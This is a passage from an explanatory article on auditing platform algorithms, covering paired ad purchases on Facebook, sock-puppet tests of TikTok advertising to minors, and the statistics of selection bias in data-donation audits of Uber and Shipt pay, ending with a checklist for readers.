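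The rating of 2.74 comes from the end of the swapped week, so any adjustment was also far from complete by then. People probably kept seeing their own advertisements on their phones, which could have slowed it. Lam and colleagues suggest that future studies last four weeks or more.

### Buying pairs of advertisements

Auditors can isolate delivery more cleanly by buying advertisements themselves. They buy two at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and change only the content. The platform's reports then show who saw each one.

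Suppose two job advertisements run on the same day and target the same audience, which is half male. Of the people shown the construction job, 70% are men, compared with 40% for the childcare job. Both advertisements faced the same conditions, including how many men were online and how much other advertisers bid to reach women, so the 30-point gap must come largely from how the platform, or the people using it, responded to the content.

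Imana and colleagues trace the method's development from a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, which gave the first evidence of biased delivery, to a 2019 study by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and others, which attributed such bias to the platform's algorithm. In the 2019 study, the researchers chose the same target audience for advertisements for lumber industry jobs and for supermarket cashier jobs. Facebook showed the lumber advertisements to an audience that was 90% male and the cashier advertisements to one that was 85% female.

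Facebook could still have argued that more men were qualified for lumber work. In 2021 Imana, Korolova and Heidemann answered this objection by comparing ads for pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and for Instacart, where most were women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn.

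Paired advertisements can't show what an ordinary person's feed contains, or how often real employers' advertisements reach too few women. Each test costs money, and the method works only for characteristics the auditor can observe. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so researchers have used voter records to build audiences whose racial makeup is known. Using these records introduces errors, and the people in the audiences become part of an experiment without their knowledge, even though nobody contributes data.

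Imana and colleagues propose that auditors get relevance scores directly from the platform. An auditor would submit an advertisement and a list of people whose race or gender the auditor knows. The platform would return the scores its algorithm gave them, with random noise added to protect their privacy. For a test of job advertisements, the noise would typically require about four times as many people as without it, and never more than 6.34 times as many. This method would avoid the problem of competing bids, but it depends on the platform cooperating and returning the scores it really uses.

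In June 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements and to have an outside reviewer check the results. Meta also said it would extend the changes to advertisements for jobs and credit. Its new system, which began operating in 2023, compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the eligible audience and adjusts delivery if the two differ too much by sex or estimated race.

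Imana and others tested that system in 2025 by buying advertisements. They found that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a landlord with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. They also criticised the settlement for counting how many times an advertisement appears rather than how many people see it, so showing an advertisement for a flat ten times to the same 100 women counts as much as showing it once to 1,000 women.

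### Testing advertising to minors with fake accounts

Paired advertisements are useful for studying how a platform distributes one advertisement. Auditors can find out what kinds of advertising reach a particular type of user by creating an account that poses as one. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from using profiling to choose advertisements for people they know, with reasonable certainty, to be under 18.

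Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested TikTok's compliance with the ban. They set up pairs of sock-puppet accounts in Germany, with one account registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. For one hour a day over ten days in December 2025, they liked, saved and watched videos on their topic and skipped the rest. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because both software and people struggled to classify its videos.

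The researchers distinguished what they call formal advertisements, which companies had bought from TikTok, from commercial posts by influencers and brands. Creators are supposed to label such posts, but many don't. The researchers used a language model that can interpret images to classify the 7,095 videos, and identified 1,346 with some kind of advertising.

| Interest and age | Formal advertisements | Influencer and brand posts | Share of those posts on the account's topic |
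|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | 148 | 92% |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 240 | 64% |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | 45 | 89% |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 233 | 92% |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 44 | 93% |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | 93 | 88% |

Some beauty advertising might appear in anyone's feed, so the researchers subtracted a baseline:

profiling effect = share of an account's advertisements on its topic − share on that topic for accounts of the same age with other interests

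Of the 148 influencer and brand posts shown to the minor interested in beauty, 136 (91.9%) were about beauty. The other two minors saw 5 beauty posts out of 89 (5.6%). The difference, 86.3 percentage points, is the profiling effect. This effect ranged from 84 to 93 points for the three minors, but only from 10 to 16 points for the formal advertisements shown to adults.

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban for formal advertisements, but that minors still receive highly personalised advertising through a gap in the law. The Act defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote, which excludes posts that brands pay influencers to make. TikTok must give creators a way to label such posts, but the Act doesn't directly require it to correct missing labels. Only 14 of the 237 influencer and brand posts the minors saw were labelled.

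The data clearly show that TikTok gave two of the three minors far fewer formal advertisements than the matching adults. It is much less clear whether TikTok profiled minors when choosing those advertisements, because the three minors received only 28 between them. Gaming advertisements made up 3 of the 7 shown to the gaming account and 2 of the 21 shown to the other minors, but seven advertisements are too few to show either profiling or compliance.

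The comparison between minors' influencer posts and adults' formal advertisements also varies both age and type of advertising. For influencer posts, adults had profiling effects of 60 to 87 points, so the difference between the ages is much smaller than in the headline figures. These posts reach people through TikTok's ordinary recommendations, which the accounts had trained by liking videos on one topic. A feed full of beauty videos will contain beauty promotions. To find out whether TikTok personalises commercial posts more than other videos, auditors would need to compare them with non-commercial videos in the same feed.

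Classification errors could also affect the results. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the software's category about 90% of the time. But the minor interested in fitness saw 876 videos, and the software classified only 44 of them as unlabelled advertising. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary videos, about 25 of those 44 would be errors, and most of the errors would be fitness videos because the feed was about fitness.

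Each row of the table also describes a single new account with one interest. The beauty pair, in which the minor received more formal advertisements than the adult, shows how much accounts can vary. Histories donated by real teenagers would reflect years of use and several interests. But because TikTok's export doesn't mark advertisements, auditors would have to classify the videos themselves, or record the teenagers' screens with their parents' consent.

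## How far results extend beyond the contributors

The TikTok advertising test used one account to represent every teenager interested in beauty. Audits that pool hundreds of people's records also generalize from a small sample, though the problem is milder. The British Uber study compared 114 drivers' hourly pay before and after dynamic pricing, but Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
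|---|---|---|
| This happened to these people | Hourly pay fell for 93 of the 114 drivers | Accurate records and a sound calculation |
| This happened to a certain share of all users | Hourly pay fell for about 82% of Uber's UK drivers | All of the above, plus contributors whose pay changed in much the same way as other drivers' |
| The algorithm caused it across the platform | Dynamic pricing cut UK drivers' pay | All of the above, plus a good estimate of what drivers would have earned without it |

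A randomised experiment can show cause and effect even among unrepresentative volunteers, as Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons did. But applying the result to all users requires evidence that the volunteers respond as others would.

Publicity often overstates the findings. Coworker.org headlined its Shipt results *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, but the figure in the text covers only workers who had sent in data. The University of Oxford announced that dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings for drivers, although Binns and colleagues write in the paper that their design can't isolate dynamic pricing's effect on pay.

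### Why 1.5 million trips are not a large sample

The Uber study's 1.5 million trips came from only 258 drivers. A driver tends to work the same areas at the same hours, so that driver's thousandth trip adds much less information than the first trip from someone new. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one driver's trips are no more alike than trips by different drivers, and 1 if they are identical. The number of unrelated trips that would give the same precision is:

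effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of trips and m the number per driver, about 5,800. The study doesn't report ρ, but even a modest value of 0.05 would give an effective sample of only about 5,100 trips. At that value, collecting more trips from the same 258 drivers would hardly help, because the effective sample could not exceed 258 ÷ 0.05 = 5,160, whereas doubling the number of drivers would double it.

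For a statement about drivers, the sample size is simply the number of drivers. Pay fell for 93 of 114, or 82%. A rough 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 93/114 and n = 114, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. It accounts only for chance, as if the 114 had been picked at random from all drivers who worked for Uber throughout both years. But these drivers signed up with Worker Info Exchange to get their data, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that those who already had problems with Uber may have been more likely to do so.

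### How a little selection distorts a result

Selection bias arises when people who contribute differ from other users in ways related to the result. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error in a sample average is always the product of three quantities:

error = r × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

In this identity, r is the correlation between contributing and the outcome across the whole population, f is the share of the population that contributed, and σ is the outcome's standard deviation. The identity is exact if the records are accurate. Auditors can't calculate r from their own data, because it depends on people who didn't contribute, but they can work out how much error a given r would cause.

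When 258 of 100,000 drivers contribute data, f is 0.00258 and the middle term is 19.7. For a yes-or-no outcome that applies to about half of drivers, σ is 0.5. A correlation of only 0.005 shifts the result by 0.005 × 19.7 × 0.5, or about 5 percentage points.

A small difference in how likely drivers are to contribute can produce such a correlation. Suppose exactly half of the 100,000 drivers lost pay, and 142 of them contribute along with 116 of the others. The audit finds that 55% lost pay, even though drivers who lost pay were only 22% more likely to contribute than those who didn't.

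Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't fix this. With 2,580 contributors and the same 22% difference, the audit would still find 55%, but the 95% interval would shrink from 49–61% to 53–57% and no longer include the true figure of 50%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a statistics blog post, explains that people calculate error bars from sampling error when they should use the total error.

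Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, an estimate based on 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

In the Shipt audit, 41% of workers lost pay, both in the first analysis and in the larger one by Calacci and Pentland. This agreement is limited evidence that the figure holds for other Shipt workers, because both groups came from the same campaign and any bias in the first would probably have carried over to the second.

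### How donors differ from people who decline

Auditors can learn about selection only if they know something about the people who didn't contribute. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) therefore recommends pairing the request for data with a questionnaire, so that people who won't share a file may still answer some questions.

In *Can We Get Rid of Bias*, Hase and Haim (2024) surveyed 345 students and 2,039 members of an online panel in Germany, then asked them to donate social media data. Only 20% of the students and 12% of the panel donated. Donors did not differ consistently from the full sample in age, gender, education or income. But the share of left-leaning people was 16 points higher among student donors and 8 points higher among panel donors. The share with strong technical skills was also higher, by 11 points among student donors and 14 points among panel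 donors.

The panel donors also used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube more often, so their files would overstate how much the whole panel used these platforms. Some students told interviewers that they hadn't donated because they never used the platforms for news and considered their data unimportant. The study was designed to measure news use, so it was losing the people with the lowest figures.

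Hase and Haim tried three remedies, which were personal technical help, an analysis of the person's own media use, and a video about how donations benefit society. None raised the donation rate or reduced the bias. Students assigned to receive help donated less often (16% to 19%) than those who were not (24%), perhaps because the help was compulsory and took more effort. The student sample was smaller than planned, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

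The most relevant evidence for audits of pay comes from Keusch et al., whose detailed results show that 38% of the German Facebook users they asked donated at least one file, though the paper's abstract implies about 27%. Among those willing to donate, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to succeed in donating for each point less they trusted Facebook on an 11-point scale. Age, education and frequency of Facebook use made no clear difference. People who distrust a company probably overlap with those it has treated badly, though the two groups aren't the same.

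People who contribute data can also differ from those who don't in what the audit measures. In *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues surveyed 2,086 Dutch people aged 50 or over, of whom 256 (12%) donated activity records from their phones. The donors reported better health and more exercise than the sample as a whole, so an average calculated from their phone records would probably overstate the sample's activity.

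Auditors can't simply reuse a correction from another study. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that different characteristics predict donation on different platforms. The political bias can also reverse. *How Representative Are Data Donations* (Bruns, 2026) describes a Dutch study, presented by Ernesto de León, in which about 500 of 4,600 people donated. The donors were less left-leaning than the full sample, the opposite of the German result.

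De León also compared relationships between variables, such as how people's characteristics relate to their use of online news. These relationships were often similar among donors and in the full sample, although some changed direction. Donated data is therefore more reliable for studying relationships than for estimating shares, but a relationship found in any one audit could still be wrong.

### What weighting and better recruitment can fix

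Weighting counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily. In the Uber study, 14% of the drivers were 50 or older, compared with 32% of all private-hire drivers in figures from Transport for London, the city's regulator. To match those figures, each older driver would count as 2.3 people, and each driver in their twenties as about a quarter of one. Such uneven weights reduce precision, so the 258 weighted drivers would provide about as much information as 184 unweighted ones.

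The benchmark may be wrong, because Transport for London counts drivers for every private-hire company. Only 32% of those drivers are under 40. A 2019 study, co-written by an Uber employee and based on Uber's own records, found that 52% were under 40, much closer to the 58% among the contributors. Binns and colleagues reasonably conclude that their sample is somewhat young but otherwise similar in age and sex to the wider workforce.

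Matching contributors to all drivers on age and sex doesn't correct for aggrieved drivers being more likely to contribute. Suppose half the drivers in every age group lost pay, and those who lost pay were twice as likely to contribute. Two-thirds of the contributors in every age group would then have lost pay, and any weighting of the age groups would still give an average of two-thirds. Weighting by age works only if, among drivers of the same age, those who lost pay were as likely to contribute as those who didn't. Hase and Haim point out that such assumptions are often untestable.

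It would help to weight by something closer to the grievance, such as trust in Uber, past disputes with the company or earnings before the change. Auditors can easily ask contributors about these, but it is hard to get the same information about drivers who did not contribute.

Researchers can extend their results beyond the contributors by recruiting from a probability panel, whose members were invited at random. The Dutch LISS panel, for example, began with a random draw from the population register. Commercial online panels, by contrast, often recruit partly online and document the process poorly, according to *Who are the online panelists and why they cannot represent the general population*.

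Even when researchers recruit from a probability panel, most people may not donate. *From Surveys to Digital Traces* (Mulder, 2026) reports that LISS invited 4,800 members to a study of WhatsApp groups. Of these, 3,598 answered the survey, 929 agreed to donate and 492 (10% of those invited) did so. But LISS already holds years of survey answers from its members, including those who refused, so researchers can measure the resulting bias and correct at least part of it.

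General panels are of little use for studying gig workers because they include too few of them. A British panel the size of LISS, with about 7,500 members, would contain around 14 Uber drivers. A licensing authority could do better by inviting a random sample of licensed drivers to make access requests.

### How strong the selection would have to be

Another approach is to calculate the lowest and highest possible results, without assuming anything about the people whose data is missing. For 100,000 drivers, of whom 93 are known to have lost pay and 21 are known not to have, the true share that lost pay could be anywhere from 0.1% (if none of the others did) to nearly 100% (if all of them did). These worst-case bounds are correct but useless when so many people are missing, and become informative when few are. If auditors picked 100 drivers at random and 90 contributed, of whom 72 had lost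 pay, the share among the 100 would be between 72% and 82%.

For volunteer samples, it is more useful to calculate how much selection it would take to overturn the finding. Let s be the share of contributors who lost pay, and k how many times as likely people who lost pay were to contribute as people who didn't. Then:

true share = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s))

| Value of k | Uber: 82% of contributors lost pay | Shipt: 41% of contributors lost pay |
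|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 82% | 41% |
| 2 | 69% | 26% |
| 3 | 60% | 19% |
| 5 | 47% | 12% |

Of the 114 continuing Uber drivers in the sample, 82% lost pay. If only half of all continuing drivers lost pay, those who did would have to be 4.4 times as likely as the others to end up in the sample. That ratio falls to 2.9 if the calculation starts from 74%, the lower end of the 95% interval. The claim that most continuing drivers lost pay can therefore hold even with considerable selection bias, but the exact figure of 82% can't. Shipt's 41% is fragile as an estimate for all workers, but even if workers who lost pay were five times as likely as the others to contribute data, about one worker in eight would have lost pay.

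Nobody has measured k for Uber drivers. In the German Facebook study (Keusch et al.), a five-point difference in trust made people roughly 1.4 times as likely to donate, well below 2.9. But that study recruited from an existing survey panel, whereas the drivers had to find Worker Info Exchange themselves, so selection among the drivers could be much stronger.

### When contributors or platforms change

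A pay change looks worse than it was when drivers with a grievance are more likely to contribute data, but it can look better if the drivers who lost pay have already quit. Suppose ten drivers earn £20 an hour, and a new formula cuts five of them to £14. The average falls by £3, to £17. If three of those five quit before the audit starts, the remaining seven average £18.29. Even if all seven contribute data, the audit finds a fall of only £1.71.

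Something similar could have happened in the Uber study, which used replies to access requests that arrived from October 2023, eight months after dynamic pricing began in London. The 114 drivers in the comparison also had to have records for every month of both years, so anyone who quit in spring 2023 because the pay was too low is missing. Auditors should report how many people left, if they can find out, and analyse those who stayed separately.

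Repeated donations have the same weakness. In the German study described in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, only half the original participants took part six months later, and the second group was noticeably older. An apparent change in how people used TikTok could therefore reflect a change in who donated. Following the same donors would solve the problem, but only 8 of the 49 original TikTok donors gave TikTok data again. Retention was higher in the Dutch panel, where 40% to 60% of earlier donors contributed to a later study, according to Mulder.

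Taking part can also change how people behave. Someone who knows that software is recording their screen may skip embarrassing videos, and the platform will then recommend fewer of them. Access requests and exports have a major advantage here because they can include data from before a person heard of the audit, such as a driver's past trips, which the audit can't have affected. Auditors can check whether recording changed behavior by comparing the first weeks of recording with an export from the weeks before.

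Feedback to contributors creates a similar risk. Drivers in the Colorado project could see how much of their fares Uber had kept, while their linked accounts continued to send data on new trips. A driver shocked by the figure might have started turning down more jobs. It is safer to analyse the trips each driver made before joining separately from those made afterwards.

The platform may also change during the study or soon afterwards. Binns and colleagues found that the gap in hourly pay between drivers who gained and drivers who lost narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. The 82% figure describes the first year of dynamic pricing and may not hold for later years. Monthly results would show whether an effect is fading, which a single average for the whole period can't do.

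### When a company calls the sample unrepresentative

Companies usually respond to these audits by disputing how typical the data are. A Shipt spokesperson said the 2020 report was "not an accurate representation" and that the company regularly reviewed its own data, according to The Verge's *Shipt workers lower pay algorithm target shopping* (2020). Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the Oxford figures.

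This is a good objection to any claim about the share of all users, such as one that applies the 41% to Shipt's whole workforce. It is strongest when the result is close. If 55% of volunteers had lost pay, the majority would disappear if workers who lost pay were about 22% more likely to contribute than those who didn't.

Contributors don't need to be representative of other users to support a claim about themselves, such as how much less Shipt paid for a particular order than its old formula would have. One verified case can also disprove a company's promise. If a company said that it never kept more than half of a fare, a single trip on which it kept 60% would show that the statement was false.

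A randomised experiment can show that a feed changed volunteers' opinions even if they are an unusual group, because the control group is equally unusual. But the effect on other people could be larger or smaller.

A company that makes this objection should also show that its other users fared differently, and only the company has the data to do so. Uber's total of £1 billion in driver earnings over three months doesn't show this. Divided among 100,000 drivers, it is about £770 a week each, or £19 an hour for a driver logged in for 40 hours a week and £13 for one logged in for 60. Uber's average share of fares doesn't show how many drivers lost pay either.

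Uber could settle the matter without releasing anyone's records. For every driver who worked throughout both years, it could calculate real pay per logged-in hour before and after the change, then publish how many gained, how many lost and by how much. It should also state how many drivers left. The auditors could write the calculation so that Uber couldn't choose a flattering definition. With the drivers' permission, Uber could run it first on the 114 contributors. If the result was also 93 losing and 21 gaining, Uber's figures for everyone else would be much more credible.

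*DiPPS* (2022) describes one way to add privacy protection if even group totals seem too revealing. Researchers sort participants' data into clusters and send the sorting model to people who didn't take part. Under local differential privacy, random noise hides each person's true answer before it leaves their device, but the researchers can still estimate how the whole population is distributed. A platform could apply the same idea to users who never joined an audit.

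Regulators could also require platforms to provide the data. Binns and colleagues point to New York and Chicago, which publish records of ride-hailing trips, and Worker Info Exchange has urged British cities to improve their public data. Such records don't depend on volunteers, so they can't be skewed by aggrieved drivers being more likely to contribute. But to repeat the comparison of individual drivers' pay, auditors would need each driver's pay and hours, and a code linking each driver's trips.

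### A checklist for readers

1. **Who is the claim about?** Look for the point where "people who took part" becomes "users" or "workers", and where "after" becomes "because of".
2. **How many people contributed?** Ignore the number of trips, videos or advertisements until you know this.
3. **How did they hear about the audit?** A protest campaign attracts people with complaints, while a paid panel may attract heavy users with good technical skills.
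4. **How many people did the auditors ask, and how many finished?** If nobody knows, treat every percentage as a description of the contributors.
5. **Did anyone compare contributors with other users on something close to the outcome?** Past pay or trust in the company is more informative than age and sex.
6. **How much selection would overturn the finding?** Put the reported share into the formula with k at 2 and 3, and see whether the conclusion still holds.
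7. **Are the same people in the "before" and "after" figures?** Check how many left in between.
8. **Did the records exist before people joined?** If not, look for signs that taking part changed what they did.
9. **Which dates does the audit cover?** Find out whether the platform has changed its system since.
10. **What would have happened otherwise?** A published old formula or a random control group is much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of two years.
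11. **Did the company answer with the same measure?** Total earnings don't rebut a finding about hourly pay, and an average doesn't rebut one about how many people lost.
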